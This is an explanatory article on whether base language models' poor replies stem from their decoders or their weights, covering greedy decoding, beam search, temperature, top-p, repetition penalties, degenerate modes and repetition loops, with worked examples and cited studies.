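# How much of a base model's unhelpfulness comes from decoding rather than from its weights

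## What are weights, what is decoding, and how can their effects be told apart?

A base model is a language model at the end of pretraining, the stage in which a neural network learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large corpus. It has not been trained as an assistant, although recent corpora may include assistant-like text. Developers turn base models into assistants through further training, called post-training. Before this, a model often responds to a request by repeating itself, drifting off topic, or continuing the question instead of answering it.

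A model's output depends on its weights and its decoder. The weights are the numbers the network has learned, and they determine the probability of every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one) given the text so far. The decoder is the procedure that uses those probabilities to pick tokens. It is a separate and often very short piece of software, and anyone who runs the model can change it without retraining. A bad reply can come from either the weights or the decoder. If changing only the decoder fixes the replies, the ability was in the weights before post-training. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) leaned towards that view of the company's own assistant training, describing it as a process that "unlocks" capabilities GPT-3 already had. The reason it gave was that the training used less than 2% of the compute and data of pretraining.

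### How the replies go wrong

Cheng, Tian and Xu (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance*, asked three current base models to find an original solution for Clara, a pre-med student with a part-time job and a 15-hour course load. Alibaba's Qwen3-8B produced "In order to entice donors, you would like to take the following approach:". Meta's Llama-3.1-8B produced another question, "How can she decide what steps she should take to solve her problem?", and Google's Gemma-3-12B produced marking instructions, with partial credit for ideas that might just work. None of these outputs helps Clara, but Llama's and Gemma's could plausibly be the next line of a document that contains the request, which in Gemma's case could be an exam paper.

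The failure most particular to base models is continuing a question instead of answering it. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper introducing the assistant InstructGPT, contains older examples from GPT-3. When asked in French for a story about a time-travelling frog, GPT-3 wrote three more story assignments. When asked about the purpose of a list in some code, it wrote four multiple-choice options and no answer. Jan Leike, who headed alignment research at OpenAI, explained this in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) by saying that GPT-3 is "trying to guess a pattern if this was text on a random webpage".

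*Improving Open-Ended Text Generation via Adaptive Decoding* (Zhu, Hao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of repetition and one of incoherence, both continuing the same two sentences about Barack Obama's birth in Honolulu. A GPT-3 base model, always taking its most probable token, restated the date and place of birth and then began the same sentence again. The smaller GPT2-XL, sampling at random from its more probable tokens, drifted into a quotation whose speaker also claims to be president. The two runs used different weights as well as different decoders, so we cannot tell from them whether the decoders caused the repetition and the drift.

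A model can also keep writing after it has answered. When OpenAI's researchers asked GPT-3 why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it gave a mock-spiritual answer, then asked and answered a new question. Cheng and colleagues counted the extreme cases, texts that reached 4,000 tokens without ending. These made up 0.05% to 4.32% of base-model outputs, depending on model and task, and at most 0.12% of outputs from the instruction-tuned versions. The count excludes texts that run on for a few hundred tokens past the answer and then end. Base models can also stop too early. They often gave an empty reply to coding prompts that ended with an end-of-code-block mark, until the researchers removed the mark.

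Finally, the answer may be wrong. GPT-3 wrote, for example, that a pumpkin is a strong magnet and pulls in a cannonball fired at it. One such output may reveal little about the weights. OpenAI's researchers noted that GPT-3 did answer the code question about half the time, so a luckier sample would have made the same weights look competent. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) argues more generally that an isolated failure may come from unstable generation, ambiguous wording or an error in extracting the answer, and that only consistent failure on similar items indicates a missing capability.

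### From probabilities to text

A language model computes the probability of a text by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, each conditioned on the tokens before it. Pretraining adjusts the weights to raise this probability for the texts in the corpus. The vocabulary includes an end-of-sequence token, which marks the end of a document, and generation stops when the decoder picks it. The model therefore assigns a probability to stopping at every step, as it does to every other token.

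To see how decoders use these probabilities, suppose a model is asked to name the capital of Australia and has so far replied with a line break and the word "Canberra". Only five tokens could come next: another line break, leading into a new quiz question (38%); end-of-sequence (32%); a comma (15%); "is" (10%); and "Canberra" again (5%).

Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Here it takes the line break every time, so the reply continues, although stopping was nearly as probable. Pure sampling draws from the model's distribution unchanged, so it stops in 32% of runs and repeats "Canberra" in 5%. *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* (2026) describes both methods as converting the model's scores into a new distribution and picking from that, with greedy decoding as the extreme case in which one token receives all the probability.

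Beam search looks further ahead by keeping several partial texts at each step and returning the one with the highest total probability. With two beams, it keeps the line break at 38% and the finished reply at 32%. If the likeliest token after the line break has a probability of 50%, the longer text falls to 19%, and more tokens can only lower it, so beam search returns the finished reply. *Impact of Decoding Methods on Human Alignment of Conversational LLMs* (2024) notes that the method can find texts that begin with an unlikely token but are the most probable overall. Its target is the mode, the most probable complete text. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that conversational and creative systems have largely abandoned beam search because highly probable text is often bad.

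Other settings reshape the distribution before the draw. Temperature, T, raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. T = 0.5 squares the probabilities, which shifts weight towards the most likely tokens, while T = 2 takes their square roots, which shifts weight towards the less likely ones. As T approaches zero, sampling turns into greedy decoding, and as T approaches infinity, all tokens become equally likely (*BEAVER*, 2025). Top-p sampling, also called nucleus sampling, keeps only the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. With p = 0.9, this keeps the first four tokens, since the first three reach only 85%. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that a very small p behaves much like greedy decoding and a very large one can allow degenerate text.

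A repetition penalty changes the logits, the raw scores that the network outputs before they are converted into probabilities. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a version in which the decoder makes an already used token less likely by dividing its logit by a factor, typically 1.1 to 1.3, if the logit is positive, or multiplying it by the same factor if it is negative. OpenAI's interfaces offer two simpler variants. A frequency penalty grows each time a token is used, while a presence penalty applies after the first use and does not grow.

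| Next token | Pure sampling | T = 0.5 | T = 2 | Top-p, p = 0.9 | Repetition penalty 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line break | 38% | 51.2% | 29.2% | 40.0% | 34.4% |
| End-of-sequence | 32% | 36.3% | 26.8% | 33.7% | 35.1% |
| Comma | 15% | 8.0% | 18.4% | 15.8% | 16.5% |
| "is" | 10% | 3.5% | 15.0% | 10.5% | 11.0% |
| "Canberra" | 5% | 0.9% | 10.6% | 0% | 3.0% |

The last column uses the natural logarithms of the original probabilities as logits. Adding a constant to every logit would leave the original probabilities unchanged but change the effect of the penalty, so the same setting can affect one model more than another. The reply already contains a line break, so the penalty lowers that token's logit too, and end-of-sequence becomes the most probable token. Greedy decoding therefore stops with the penalty, where it continued without it. Here a rule against repetition fixed a failure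 to stop, which is a reason not to expect each failure to have its own setting.

### Post-training and how researchers score it

Post-training changes the weights. In instruction tuning, developers train the model on pairs of instructions and good responses, raising the probability of the response given the instruction. Reinforcement learning (RL) uses scores instead of example responses, and produces an RL-trained model. For InstructGPT, people ranked several outputs, developers trained a second network (the reward model) to predict the rankings, and the training algorithm adjusted GPT-3's weights to make outputs with a high predicted rank more likely. On mathematics problems, an automatic check of the final answer can replace the human judges. The usual algorithm for these problems, GRPO, samples a group of answers to each problem and makes those that score above the group's average more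 likely.

Checkable problems are also simple to score. pass@1 is the average accuracy of a single sampled answer, and pass@k is the share of problems that at least one of k sampled answers solves. The two scores can differ widely. A model with a 10% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt has an 81% chance of solving it at least once in 16 attempts, so a base model with a low pass@1 may still be able to produce the solution.

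Another language model usually judges replies to open-ended requests. In MT-Bench, each conversation has a request and a follow-up, and GPT-4 scores each reply from 1 to 10, with slight variation between runs. AlpacaEval compares a model's replies with those of another model and reports how often the first model wins, corrected for length because judges tend to favour longer replies. A win rate of 50% means the two models are rated equally good. In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) found that win rates against an instruction-tuned model are in the low single digits for typical base-model output and above 10% for models that give reasonable replies.

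### Measuring the decoder's share

The way to separate the two influences is to hold the weights fixed, change the decoder, and see how far the score moves towards that of the post-trained model. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, express the result as a recovery rate:

recovery rate = (score with the intervention − base score) ÷ (post-trained score − base score)

If a base model scores 20, its post-trained version 60, and the base model with a new decoder 40, the recovery rate is 50%. The rate is negative if the new decoder lowers the base model's score, and above 100% if it raises the score past the post-trained version's. At 100% the scores are equal, but the two systems may succeed on different problems. The rate is also sensitive to noise, because the gap between the base and post-trained scores is often small. In repeated runs by Zhang and colleagues,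 one base model's pass@1 ranged from about 8.2% to 10.26%, a spread of roughly a fifth of the gap between it and the RL-trained version.

The prompt complicates this scheme because it changes the next-token probabilities without changing the weights or the decoder. OpenAI's researchers conceded that their GPT-3 samples did not fully reflect its ability to answer questions, because nobody had prompted it into a question-answering mode. URIAL, a well-known prompt by Bill Yuchen Lin and colleagues, does this with three sample exchanges and a set of rules. In *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) noticed that URIAL's creators had also used a temperature of 0 and a repetition penalty of 1.15, whereas MT-Bench by default varies the temperature by topic and applies no penalty. Part of the prompt's apparent success turned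 out to come from these decoding settings. Formatting can cause assistants to fail at a task as well. When Cheng and colleagues passed unfinished sentences to instruction-tuned models as chat messages, the models often offered to elaborate or asked what the user wanted instead of completing the sentence.

Decoders also differ in how much information they bring with them. A temperature is one number, the same for every request. Power sampling, which draws whole texts in proportion to their base-model probability raised to a power above 1, is nearly as generic, though far more expensive to run. Hewitt and colleagues built something more specific. Their decoder multiplies the base model's distribution by a hand-written one and rescales:

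p(w | x) = p_base(w | x) × p_rules(w | x) ÷ Z(x)

Here w is the next token, x is the text so far, and Z(x) is the sum that makes the probabilities add up to one. Three rules define the hand-written part. The first steadily raises the end-of-sequence score as the reply gets longer, which makes the odds of stopping about 400 times higher after 100 tokens than they would be without the rule. The second subtracts 1.5 points from every token already used, which cuts its odds to a little over a fifth of their original value. The third shifts the scores of 15 tokens by fixed amounts. For example, "I" loses 5 points and "should" loses 6, because the researchers had seen base models use such words to refuse requests by mistake. They tuned the rules on a separate set of 56 instructions. They didn't train any weights, but the rules give the decoder some human knowledge of what an assistant's reply looks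 like.

Zhang and colleagues used a decoder that runs the base model and its RL-trained version side by side. Wherever the two models' most probable tokens differ, it inserts the RL-trained model's choice; elsewhere it samples from the base model. The base model's weights never change, but the inserted tokens come from a second set of weights. A high recovery rate for this decoder therefore shows where the two models differ, but it isn't evidence that the base model could have done as well alone.

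*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) provides a unit for comparing such cases: the length in bits of the shortest program that reaches a given score on a task when it has access to the model's weights. Standard software libraries don't count towards this length, but any prompt, data or additional weights do. Setting a temperature therefore adds almost nothing and Hewitt's rules fit in a script of about 70 lines, but the two-model decoder must include whatever distinguishes the RL-trained weights from the base ones. The minimum length is uncomputable, so a working program gives only an upper bound. The measure also ignores running time, which favours slow methods such as power sampling.

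The shares of the decoder and the weights also don't have to add up to 100%. Suppose that a base model scores 20 with a plain decoder and 40 with a careful one, and that its post-trained version scores 60 and 62 with the same decoders. The careful decoder adds 20 points with the base weights and 2 with the post-trained weights. Decoding therefore accounts for almost half of the full 42-point difference if the decoder changes first and about 5% if the weights change first, and neither figure is the correct one. This pattern is realistic, since Zhao and colleagues found that base models are sensitive to decoding settings and instruction-tuned models are robust to them. Zhang and colleagues also caution against reading recovery rates as independent contributions that sum to the whole gain.

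The choice of baseline decoder can matter just as much. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, Qwen3-4B-Base scored 10.00% with standard sampling and 16.67% with greedy decoding, while its RL-trained version scored 23.13%. Switching from sampling to greedy decoding recovers about half the gap, but the same greedy answers count as no improvement if greedy decoding is the baseline. The exact share is unreliable because the greedy score comes from a single run, in which the model solved five problems.

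## Why is the most probable text often bad text?

Greedy decoding beat sampling in the AIME example, where every problem has one correct answer, but decoders that search for high-probability text usually do worse in open-ended writing. The single most probable text can be very unlike the texts that together make up most of the model's probability.

### A mode that almost never occurs

Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time and someone flips it 100 times. The most probable sequence is 100 heads, because heads is the likelier result on every flip. Its probability is 0.6 to the power 100, or about one in 15 sextillion (1.5 × 10²²). Any particular sequence of 60 heads and 40 tails is 11 million times less probable. But there are about 1.4 × 10²⁸ of them, so 8% of runs produce one, and about 97% of runs have between 50 and 70 heads. Information theorists call such sequences the typical set.

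Yoshida (2023), in *Making the Most of your Model*, credits the coin example to earlier writers and adds a version with words. A program writes four-word sentences such as "Joe eats delicious toast". For each position it has one common word, with a probability of 10%, and 90 rarer words with 1% each. The most probable sentence consists of the four common words and appears once in 10,000 draws, while 66% of sentences contain no common word at all. Always printing the most probable sentence would give the blandest one the program can write. That could suit a technical manual, as Yoshida points out, but it would make poor fiction. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* makes the same point about real models, noting that a text that is as probable as possible at every step is entirely predictable and so carries almost no information.

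### GPT-2 under different decoders

Holtzman, Buys and colleagues gave the classic demonstration in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019). They used GPT-2 Large, a base model with 762 million weights, which is tiny by current standards. They gave it openings of up to 40 tokens from web documents it had not seen in training, and generated 5,000 continuations of at most 200 tokens with each decoder. Besides the methods described earlier, they tried top-k sampling, which draws from the k most probable tokens regardless of how much probability those tokens have.

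The first measure was perplexity, the inverse of the geometric mean of the probabilities a model assigns to each token. Human continuations had a perplexity of 12.38, so GPT-2 assigned each human-written token a probability of about 8% on average. Beam search output had a perplexity of 1.48, or about 68% per token. The second measure was the share of texts that ended in a loop, repeating the same phrase at least three times in a row. The third, HUSE, combines human ratings of how typical a text seems with the model's probabilities, and is higher when generated texts are harder to tell from human ones. For HUSE, 20 people rated each of 200 texts per decoder.

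| Text | Perplexity | Ends in a loop | HUSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 12.38 | 0.28% | – |
| Greedy decoding | 1.50 | 73.66% | – |
| Beam search, 16 beams | 1.48 | 28.94% | – |
| Pure sampling | 22.73 | 0.22% | 0.67 |
| Temperature 0.9 | 10.25 | 0.66% | 0.79 |
| Top-k, k = 40 | 6.88 | 0.78% | 0.19 |
| Top-k, k = 40, temperature 0.7 | 3.48 | 8.86% | 0.08 |
| Top-k, k = 640 | 13.82 | 0.28% | 0.94 |
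| Top-p, p = 0.95 | 13.13 | 0.36% | 0.97 |

Greedy decoding and beam search produced text that was far more probable than human text, and much of it looped. Given a news story about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, beam search with 32 beams wrote "Universidad Nacional Autónoma de México" over and over. With 64 or more beams, it ended the text immediately. Pure sampling almost never looped, but its text was less probable than human text and often made no sense. In its continuation of the same story, the unicorns became cattle called "Bolivian Cavalleros" who say "Lunch, marge."

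Any decoder that rules tokens out completely gets a HUSE score near zero, so the researchers scored top-k and top-p after mixing back in 10% of the full distribution. HUSE also rewards diversity, which helps explain why top-k with k = 40 scored below pure sampling.

Holtzman and colleagues argued that a better search for probable text would not produce human-like text, because human text is much less probable than what beam search had already found. Drawing on the philosopher Paul Grice's account of conversation, they conjectured that people avoid stating the obvious, and that larger models trained to predict one word at a time would therefore have the same problem. The coin example suggests a simpler reason. Most of what any varied source produces is less probable than its single most probable outcome, whatever the speakers intend. Neither explanation accounts for the loops, which continue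 because each repetition of a phrase makes the next one more probable.

### Searching for the true mode

Beam search only approximates the mode. In *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) found the exact mode for a translation model, a network that predicts a translation token by token from the source sentence. They started with the probability of beam search's translation, then explored other translations token by token. Adding a token can never raise a text's probability, so they could abandon a partial translation as soon as it became less probable than the most probable complete translation found so far. This search is slow, but it guarantees that the final result is the model's most probable translation.

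When a model translated 2,169 English news sentences into German, the most probable translation was empty for 51.8% of them, and for almost all of those longer than 40 tokens. The quality score BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale up to 100, fell from 30.3 with ten-beam search to 2.1 with exact search, which always finds the most probable translation. Ordinary beam search was usable because it missed that translation for 57.7% of the sentences. A larger model's most probable translation was still empty for 25.8% of sentences.

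Stahlberg and Byrne called this bias towards short outputs a serious model error. Requiring translations to be at least a quarter of the source sentence's length helped little, since many then came out at less than half the source's length. But exact search did well when they fixed the length to that of the human translation. On the 48% of the test set where this was feasible, it scored 37.9, against 37.0 for beam search. The model's probabilities were a good guide only when comparing translations of equal length.

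Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, objected that the mode is a poor summary of what a model has learned. A short mode does not imply that the model expects short translations, just as 100 heads being a biased coin's most probable sequence does not imply that the coin never lands tails. To examine the whole distribution, they drew 1,000 pure samples per sentence, translating between English and German, Nepali or Sinhala. For news text translated between German and English, the 1,000 samples for a sentence together covered only 7% to 9% of the probability, and for more than half of the sentences they did not include beam search's translation. Depending on the language pair, 3% to 33% of the test sentences produced at least one empty sample, but those sentences averaged only 1.2 empty samples per 1,000.

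The samples resembled human translations more closely in length and word choice than beam search's output did, but a single sample was still a worse translation. Across all six directions on the test sets, samples averaged 22.4 on METEOR, another measure of similarity to a human translation, and beam search averaged 28.6. Eikema and Aziz then tried minimum Bayes risk decoding, which draws a set of samples and returns the one most similar on average to the others. With 30 samples, this scored 28.8. An occasional empty translation does no harm because it resembles none of the others. Replacing exact search with a decoder that used the whole distribution thus made a seemingly broken model competitive without changing its weights.

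### Why pure sampling loses the thread

Pure sampling avoids the mode but takes a small risk at every token. If 2% of the probability at each step lies on tokens that would spoil the text, a 100-token text has about a 13% chance (0.98^100) of avoiding them all, and a 200-token text has less than a 2% chance. A model with a tenth of the risk, 0.2% per step, would keep 82% of its 100-token texts clean but only 37% of its 500-token texts. Holtzman and colleagues blamed an "unreliable tail" of tens of thousands of individually improbable tokens whose combined probability is too high.

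The calculation treats the steps as independent, which probably understates the damage. A model is trained to predict the next token of human text, but when it generates, it continues its own output, and one odd token puts it in a context that was rare in training. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, measured the effect in base models from 2023 and 2024 with up to 72 billion weights. They compared a model's entropy, its average uncertainty about its own next token, with its average loss on human text. The two should match, but as the text went on, the loss stayed level or fell slightly while the entropy of generated text kept rising.

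Larger models did little better. Cao and colleagues suggest that rare tokens may be why. Suppose a model derails whenever it generates something it saw only once in training. More data removes some of these cases, but language has so many rare words and ideas that new ones keep appearing. For Wikipedia articles and stories, the mismatch shrank so slowly with scale that, at a typical rate, cutting it to a tenth would take about ten billion times as much data. Larger models improved noticeably on code, which has fewer rarities.

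Instruction-tuned models still write long, coherent texts. Cao and colleagues found that instruction tuning lowered entropy and raised the loss on human text, as cutting off the tail of the distribution does. The largest tuned models ended up with too little entropy. Some of the coherence that post-training adds is therefore the kind a decoder can supply.

### What top-p repairs and what it discards

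If the bad 2% consists of the least probable tokens, top-p sampling with p = 0.95 generally removes it at every step, and the chance of a clean 100-token text rises from 13% to nearly 100%. GPT-2's results fit this account. Top-p lowered perplexity from 22.73 to 13.13, close to the human 12.38, and loops stayed rare. Top-p also adapts to the context, keeping many tokens where many continuations are plausible and few where the probability is concentrated on a few, whereas top-k always keeps the same number.

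Truncation also removes good tokens. Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022), in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing*, showed that GPT-2 Large gave "Trump" a probability of 96% in a document beginning with "Donald". Top-p sampling with p = 0.95 then keeps only "Trump", so the next word can never be "Duck". After "My name", it likewise keeps "is" and excludes "was". Their alternative, η-sampling, removes a token only if its own probability is below a threshold, and the threshold is lower when many continuations are plausible.

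Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *The Truncation Blind Spot*, counted how often human writers choose a token that top-p would exclude. Averaged over five open models and three kinds of text, top-p excluded 8.0% of human tokens at p = 0.9 and 3.9% at p = 0.95. In a separate analysis of GPT-2, the excluded tokens were mostly content words. If the exclusions were independent, which they may not be, a decoder with p = 0.95 could reproduce only about 2% of 100-token human passages. In a second comparison, top-p with p = 0.9 excluded 8.8% of human tokens, while η-sampling excluded 5.3% and kept slightly more of the probability.

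Whether truncation is worth using depends on the model. *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (2026) compared six truncation settings with plain temperature sampling on ten models. Some models kept their accuracy between temperatures of 0.7 and 1.3, and for those no truncation setting improved on plain sampling at 0.7 or 1.0. Truncation helped models whose accuracy collapsed as the temperature rose. Post-training the same base model differently halved this sensitivity to temperature.

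### Is a bad mode the model's fault?

Stahlberg and Byrne attributed their model's empty translations to model error. Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, argue that even a model without error could give the same outputs the highest probability if its training data contained a little repetitive noise.

Suppose that a sentence has 20 good translations, all equally likely, and that a fraction ε of the training examples contain one of ten bad outputs instead, such as an empty text or a copy of the source. A perfect model gives each good translation a probability of (1 − ε)/20 and each bad output ε/10. A bad output becomes the mode only if

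ε/10 > (1 − ε)/20, that is, if ε > 1/3.

If the task is instead to write an abstract for a scientific paper, 2¹⁰⁰ different abstracts might be suitable. The probability of good text is split among so many abstracts that a bad output becomes the mode once ε exceeds about 8 × 10⁻³⁰. If one training example in a trillion is bad, a perfect model must have a bad mode, although sampling from it would produce a bad output only once in a trillion draws.

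Real training data contain far more noise than that. In Europarl, a collection of European Parliament proceedings widely used to train translation systems, Yoshida found that 0.39% of the German texts were paired with an empty English one. At that rate, the empty text is the most probable translation of any sentence that has more than about 256 equally likely good translations. Eight independent choices between two wordings are enough to produce 256.

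Other noise in the training data degrades samples but not the mode. If each word in a set of 100-word stories had a one-in-ten chance of being misspelled, a perfect model's samples would contain ten mistakes on average, and only about one in 38,000 would have none. The mode would still be free of errors. Incoherence under pure sampling could therefore also come partly from the data.

Yoshida and colleagues found exact modes for Meta's LLaMA-7B, a base model from 2023, on 1,000 instructions. The mode was empty for 70.7% of them, compared with 16% for Alpaca and 7.7% for Guanaco, two instruction-tuned versions of the same model. LLaMA's non-empty modes often repeated the prompt, but most of them were for factual questions with a single answer. The noise argument predicts this, because the probability of a good answer to such a question is split among few alternatives. The argument also fits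 the results of power sampling, which favours likely texts and does better on reasoning problems as a result. *When are likely answers right?* (2026), a comparison of eight decoding methods on 14 recent models, reports that a model's probabilities can often separate correct from incorrect pairs of prompt and answer.

The opposing view puts the fault in likelihood training, the standard method of raising the probability of the training texts. The penalty for a token that does occur grows without limit as its predicted probability approaches zero, so a model has to keep some probability on almost everything. Hewitt, Manning and Liang describe the result as a mixture:

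p_model = λ × p_true + (1 − λ) × p_smooth

Here p_true is the true distribution of the next token, p_smooth is close to uniform over the vocabulary, and λ is near 1. On this account, the tail is an error that the model adds to the true distribution, and truncation is meant to remove it. In *MIXCE*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2023) add that likelihood training penalises a model only weakly for giving probability to text that no person would write. They fine-tuned GPT-2 models with a second training term that favours tokens to which the model already gives high probability. People preferred pure samples from these models to those from models trained in the usual way. With a carefully tuned top-p, the two did about equally well, so for these models decoding could make up for most of the flaw in training.

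Finding that a model's most probable text is empty can't settle the dispute, because smoothing produces that result as easily as noise does. Suppose smoothing spreads 1% of the probability evenly over 50,000 tokens. The empty reply then has a probability of at least one in five million, because it only requires end-of-sequence at the first step. A 100-token text as predictable as GPT-2's greedy output, at two-thirds per token, has a probability of about 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁸. Even a well-formed and very predictable reply of that length is therefore tens of billions of times less probable than an empty one.

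There is some evidence of model error apart from the mode itself. Yoshida's thesis describes an experiment by Shi and colleagues (2020), who gave a translation model a different end-of-sequence token for each position in the text. Beam search then returned empty translations much less often. This suggests that the ordinary models had learned to predict the end token from the ends of long texts, and wrongly predicted it at the beginning too. Yoshida replies that this generalization is reasonable, because the data also contain translations that break off after one word, and someone who had seen those would not think an empty one extremely unlikely. Yoshida and colleagues do not claim that current models are free of error, since classifiers can still distinguish the models' samples from their training text.

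To judge a base model whose most probable text, or mode, is bad, we need to know which other texts it ranks highly. Yoshida and colleagues searched for the most probable text of a fixed number of tokens. For a Chinese headline about a bombing in Thailand, a translation model's overall mode was empty, with a probability of about 0.04%. Its most probable 12-token translation was "The bombing of the Thai tourist zone killed four people." A small GPT-2 model fine-tuned on short stories gave similar results, with fluent modes once the length was sufficient. But the search required so much computation that these tests stopped at 12 tokens, and fixing the length would not have prevented the loops in GPT-2's 200-token texts.

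For LLaMA-7B they used an approximate search. During beam search, a small classifier estimated whether each partial reply would turn into a good one, and the search added this estimate to the usual score. On 248 instructions, human raters preferred the guided replies in 55% of cases and those of ordinary beam search in 30.5%. LLaMA's weights did not change and had never been trained to follow instructions. But the classifier had learned from 14,000 instructions with replies scored by a reward model, so it added knowledge of what people like to the decoder, as Hewitt and colleagues' hand-written rules did. Ordinary beam search was also a weak baseline, since it often returned nothing. On prompts where it did return something, the reward model still scored the guided reply higher 60% of the time and the ordinary one higher 19% of the time.

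## What keeps a model in a repetition loop?

The weights explain much of how a repetition loop starts, but the decoder has more influence on whether it ends. With some decoders, a loop that passes a certain point cannot end.

### How one repeat leads to the next

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Break the Loop*, trained a network about the size of GPT-2 Large on Wikitext-103, which contains over 100 million words of Wikipedia articles. When the model continued an article about a lunar crater with greedy decoding, it soon began repeating the sentence "The South Crater is located on the southern edge of the northern highlands". Back-to-back repeats of a sentence make up only about 0.02% of the training corpus.

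Xu and colleagues took 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia, 1,000 from books, and 1,000 strings of random tokens. They repeated each one up to 100 times, fed the result to a language model, and recorded the probability of every token in every copy. By the second copy, over 90% of the tokens were more probable than in the first, even in the random strings. The probabilities kept rising with further copies and then levelled off. The researchers call this rise self-reinforcement. It was stronger for sentences that were probable to begin with, the kind that greedy decoding and beam search produce.

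A model that looped under greedy decoding hardly looped under top-p sampling with the same weights. In 100-word continuations, 44.2% of the four-word sequences were repeats under greedy decoding, compared with 1.4% under top-p sampling (p = 0.9) and 1.1% in human text. Xu and colleagues also fine-tuned the model on artificially repeated sentences, training it to make each copy half as probable as the one before. This lowered the greedy figure to 22.0%. Changing the decoder thus closed about 99% of the gap to human text, while changing the weights closed about half. Fine-tuning still helped under top-p sampling, where people preferred the fine-tuned model's text to the original model's 65% of the time.

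### Why models learn to copy

Li, Lan and colleagues (2023), in *Repetition In Repetition Out*, traced repetition to the training data. They sorted the texts in each of five corpora by how repetitive they were, divided each corpus into six parts of equal length, and trained a separate GPT-2 model on each part. Models trained on more repetitive parts produced more repetitive greedy output, and the output contained over ten times as much repetition as the training text.

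Repetitive texts may differ from others in many ways, so the researchers also ran an intervention on complete corpora. During training, they hid a random 60% of the repeated phrases from the network's attention so it could not use them to predict later words. With Wikitext-103, the share of repeated two-word sequences in the greedy output fell from 47.1% to 9.8%, compared with 3.6% in human text. Hiding the same number of randomly chosen tokens lowered it only to 38.3%.

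The intervention also made the model worse at predicting human text, raising its perplexity from 22.0 to 28.3. Copying helps with prediction because an article about a crater will keep mentioning the crater. When Li and colleagues hid the earlier occurrences of such topical words from an ordinary GPT-2, it became noticeably worse at predicting the later ones.

Larger models repeated themselves less, but in Meta's OPT family most of the improvement came below 6.7 billion weights, and the 66-billion-weight model still repeated itself a lot. Instruction tuning reduced repetition only with suitable data. In the output of the base model Llama-2-7B, 47.8% of two-word sequences were repeats. The share fell to 15.1% after tuning on Alpaca, a set of instructions and responses with little repetition, but rose to 54.1% after tuning on instruction data made from Wikitext-103. Some of the fluency credited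 to assistant training may therefore come from the style of the training texts.

Copying depends partly on induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and make whatever followed it more probable. Researchers have also found repetition neurons, which become more active once a text starts repeating. Doan, Hiraoka and Inui (2025), in *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning*, switched off both kinds of component in Llama-3.1-8B. They then gave the model ten labelled examples and asked it to label a new string according to whether it followed a pattern, as "XHXH" does.

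Removing the three strongest of the model's 1,024 attention heads lowered recall by more than 75 percentage points on letter strings that did follow the pattern. Switching off repetition neurons in the last layers lowered recall by up to 60 points. Switching them off in the middle layers lowered recall only slightly and still reduced repetition in generated text. Removing all the heads and neurons involved in copying would therefore damage the model's ability to learn from examples in a prompt, which is one of the main ways to get useful work out of a base model.

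Training data alone does not explain what keeps a model in a repetition loop. Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition*, compared 17 existing models with a simple test. Starting from two random tokens, the model repeatedly adds the most probable next token, given only the latest two. The test counts how many of 96 random starts end with one token repeating forever.

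Seven of the models were trained on the same corpus, the Pile, and fell into two groups by size. Pythia-160M got stuck in this way from 43% of starts. GPT-Neo-125M, which has a similar architecture and comes from the same laboratory, got stuck from 5%, and similar-sized models with two other architectures, RWKV and Mamba, never did. The larger versions of Pythia and GPT-Neo also differed, so corpus and size together do not determine how often a model gets stuck.

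This finding is narrow. Vera Zúñiga gave the models only two tokens at a time, with no prompt, and did not examine ordinary generated text. Adding a nine-token prefix can change a model's result almost completely. The models also differed in tokenizer and training schedule. Vera Zúñiga acknowledges that comparing finished models cannot refute an experiment that changed the training itself.

### When the decoder closes the exit

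Chen and Wang (2026), in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, take a loop that has already started and work out whether the model can still leave it. Inside a loop the text so far is fully known. It consists of the opening, n complete copies of the repeated passage, and the beginning of the next copy. The decoder therefore gives each further loop token a definite probability. If q₁ to q_L are these probabilities for the L tokens of one copy, the chance of completing that copy is

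Q_n = q₁ × q₂ × … × q_L

and the chance that the loop survives for m more copies is

Q_n × Q_(n+1) × … × Q_(n+m−1).

A single pass of the network over the repeated text gives all the numbers needed, without generating anything.

Under pure sampling, every token in the vocabulary has some probability, so the loop token's probability q is below 1 at every position and the model can leave the loop at any step. Top-p sampling can remove this possibility. If p is above one half and q is at least p, the loop token must be the most probable token, and it reaches the threshold alone. The decoder then discards every other token, which makes the loop token certain and locks the position. If q is below p, at least one other token remains, so the position does not lock. Greedy decoding locks a position whenever the loop token ranks first, even if q is well below p. The whole loop locks only if every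 position in it does.

A model might give the four tokens of a loop probabilities of 97%, 99%, 95% and 80%. Under pure sampling, the chance of another copy is 73%, and the chance of ten more copies at these probabilities is 4%. Under top-p sampling with p = 0.9, the first three tokens become certain because each has a probability above 90%. If the strongest alternative to the fourth has a probability of 12%, the decoder keeps both and rescales the loop token from 80% to 87%. The loop can then break only at the fourth token, and the chance of ten more copies rises to 25%.

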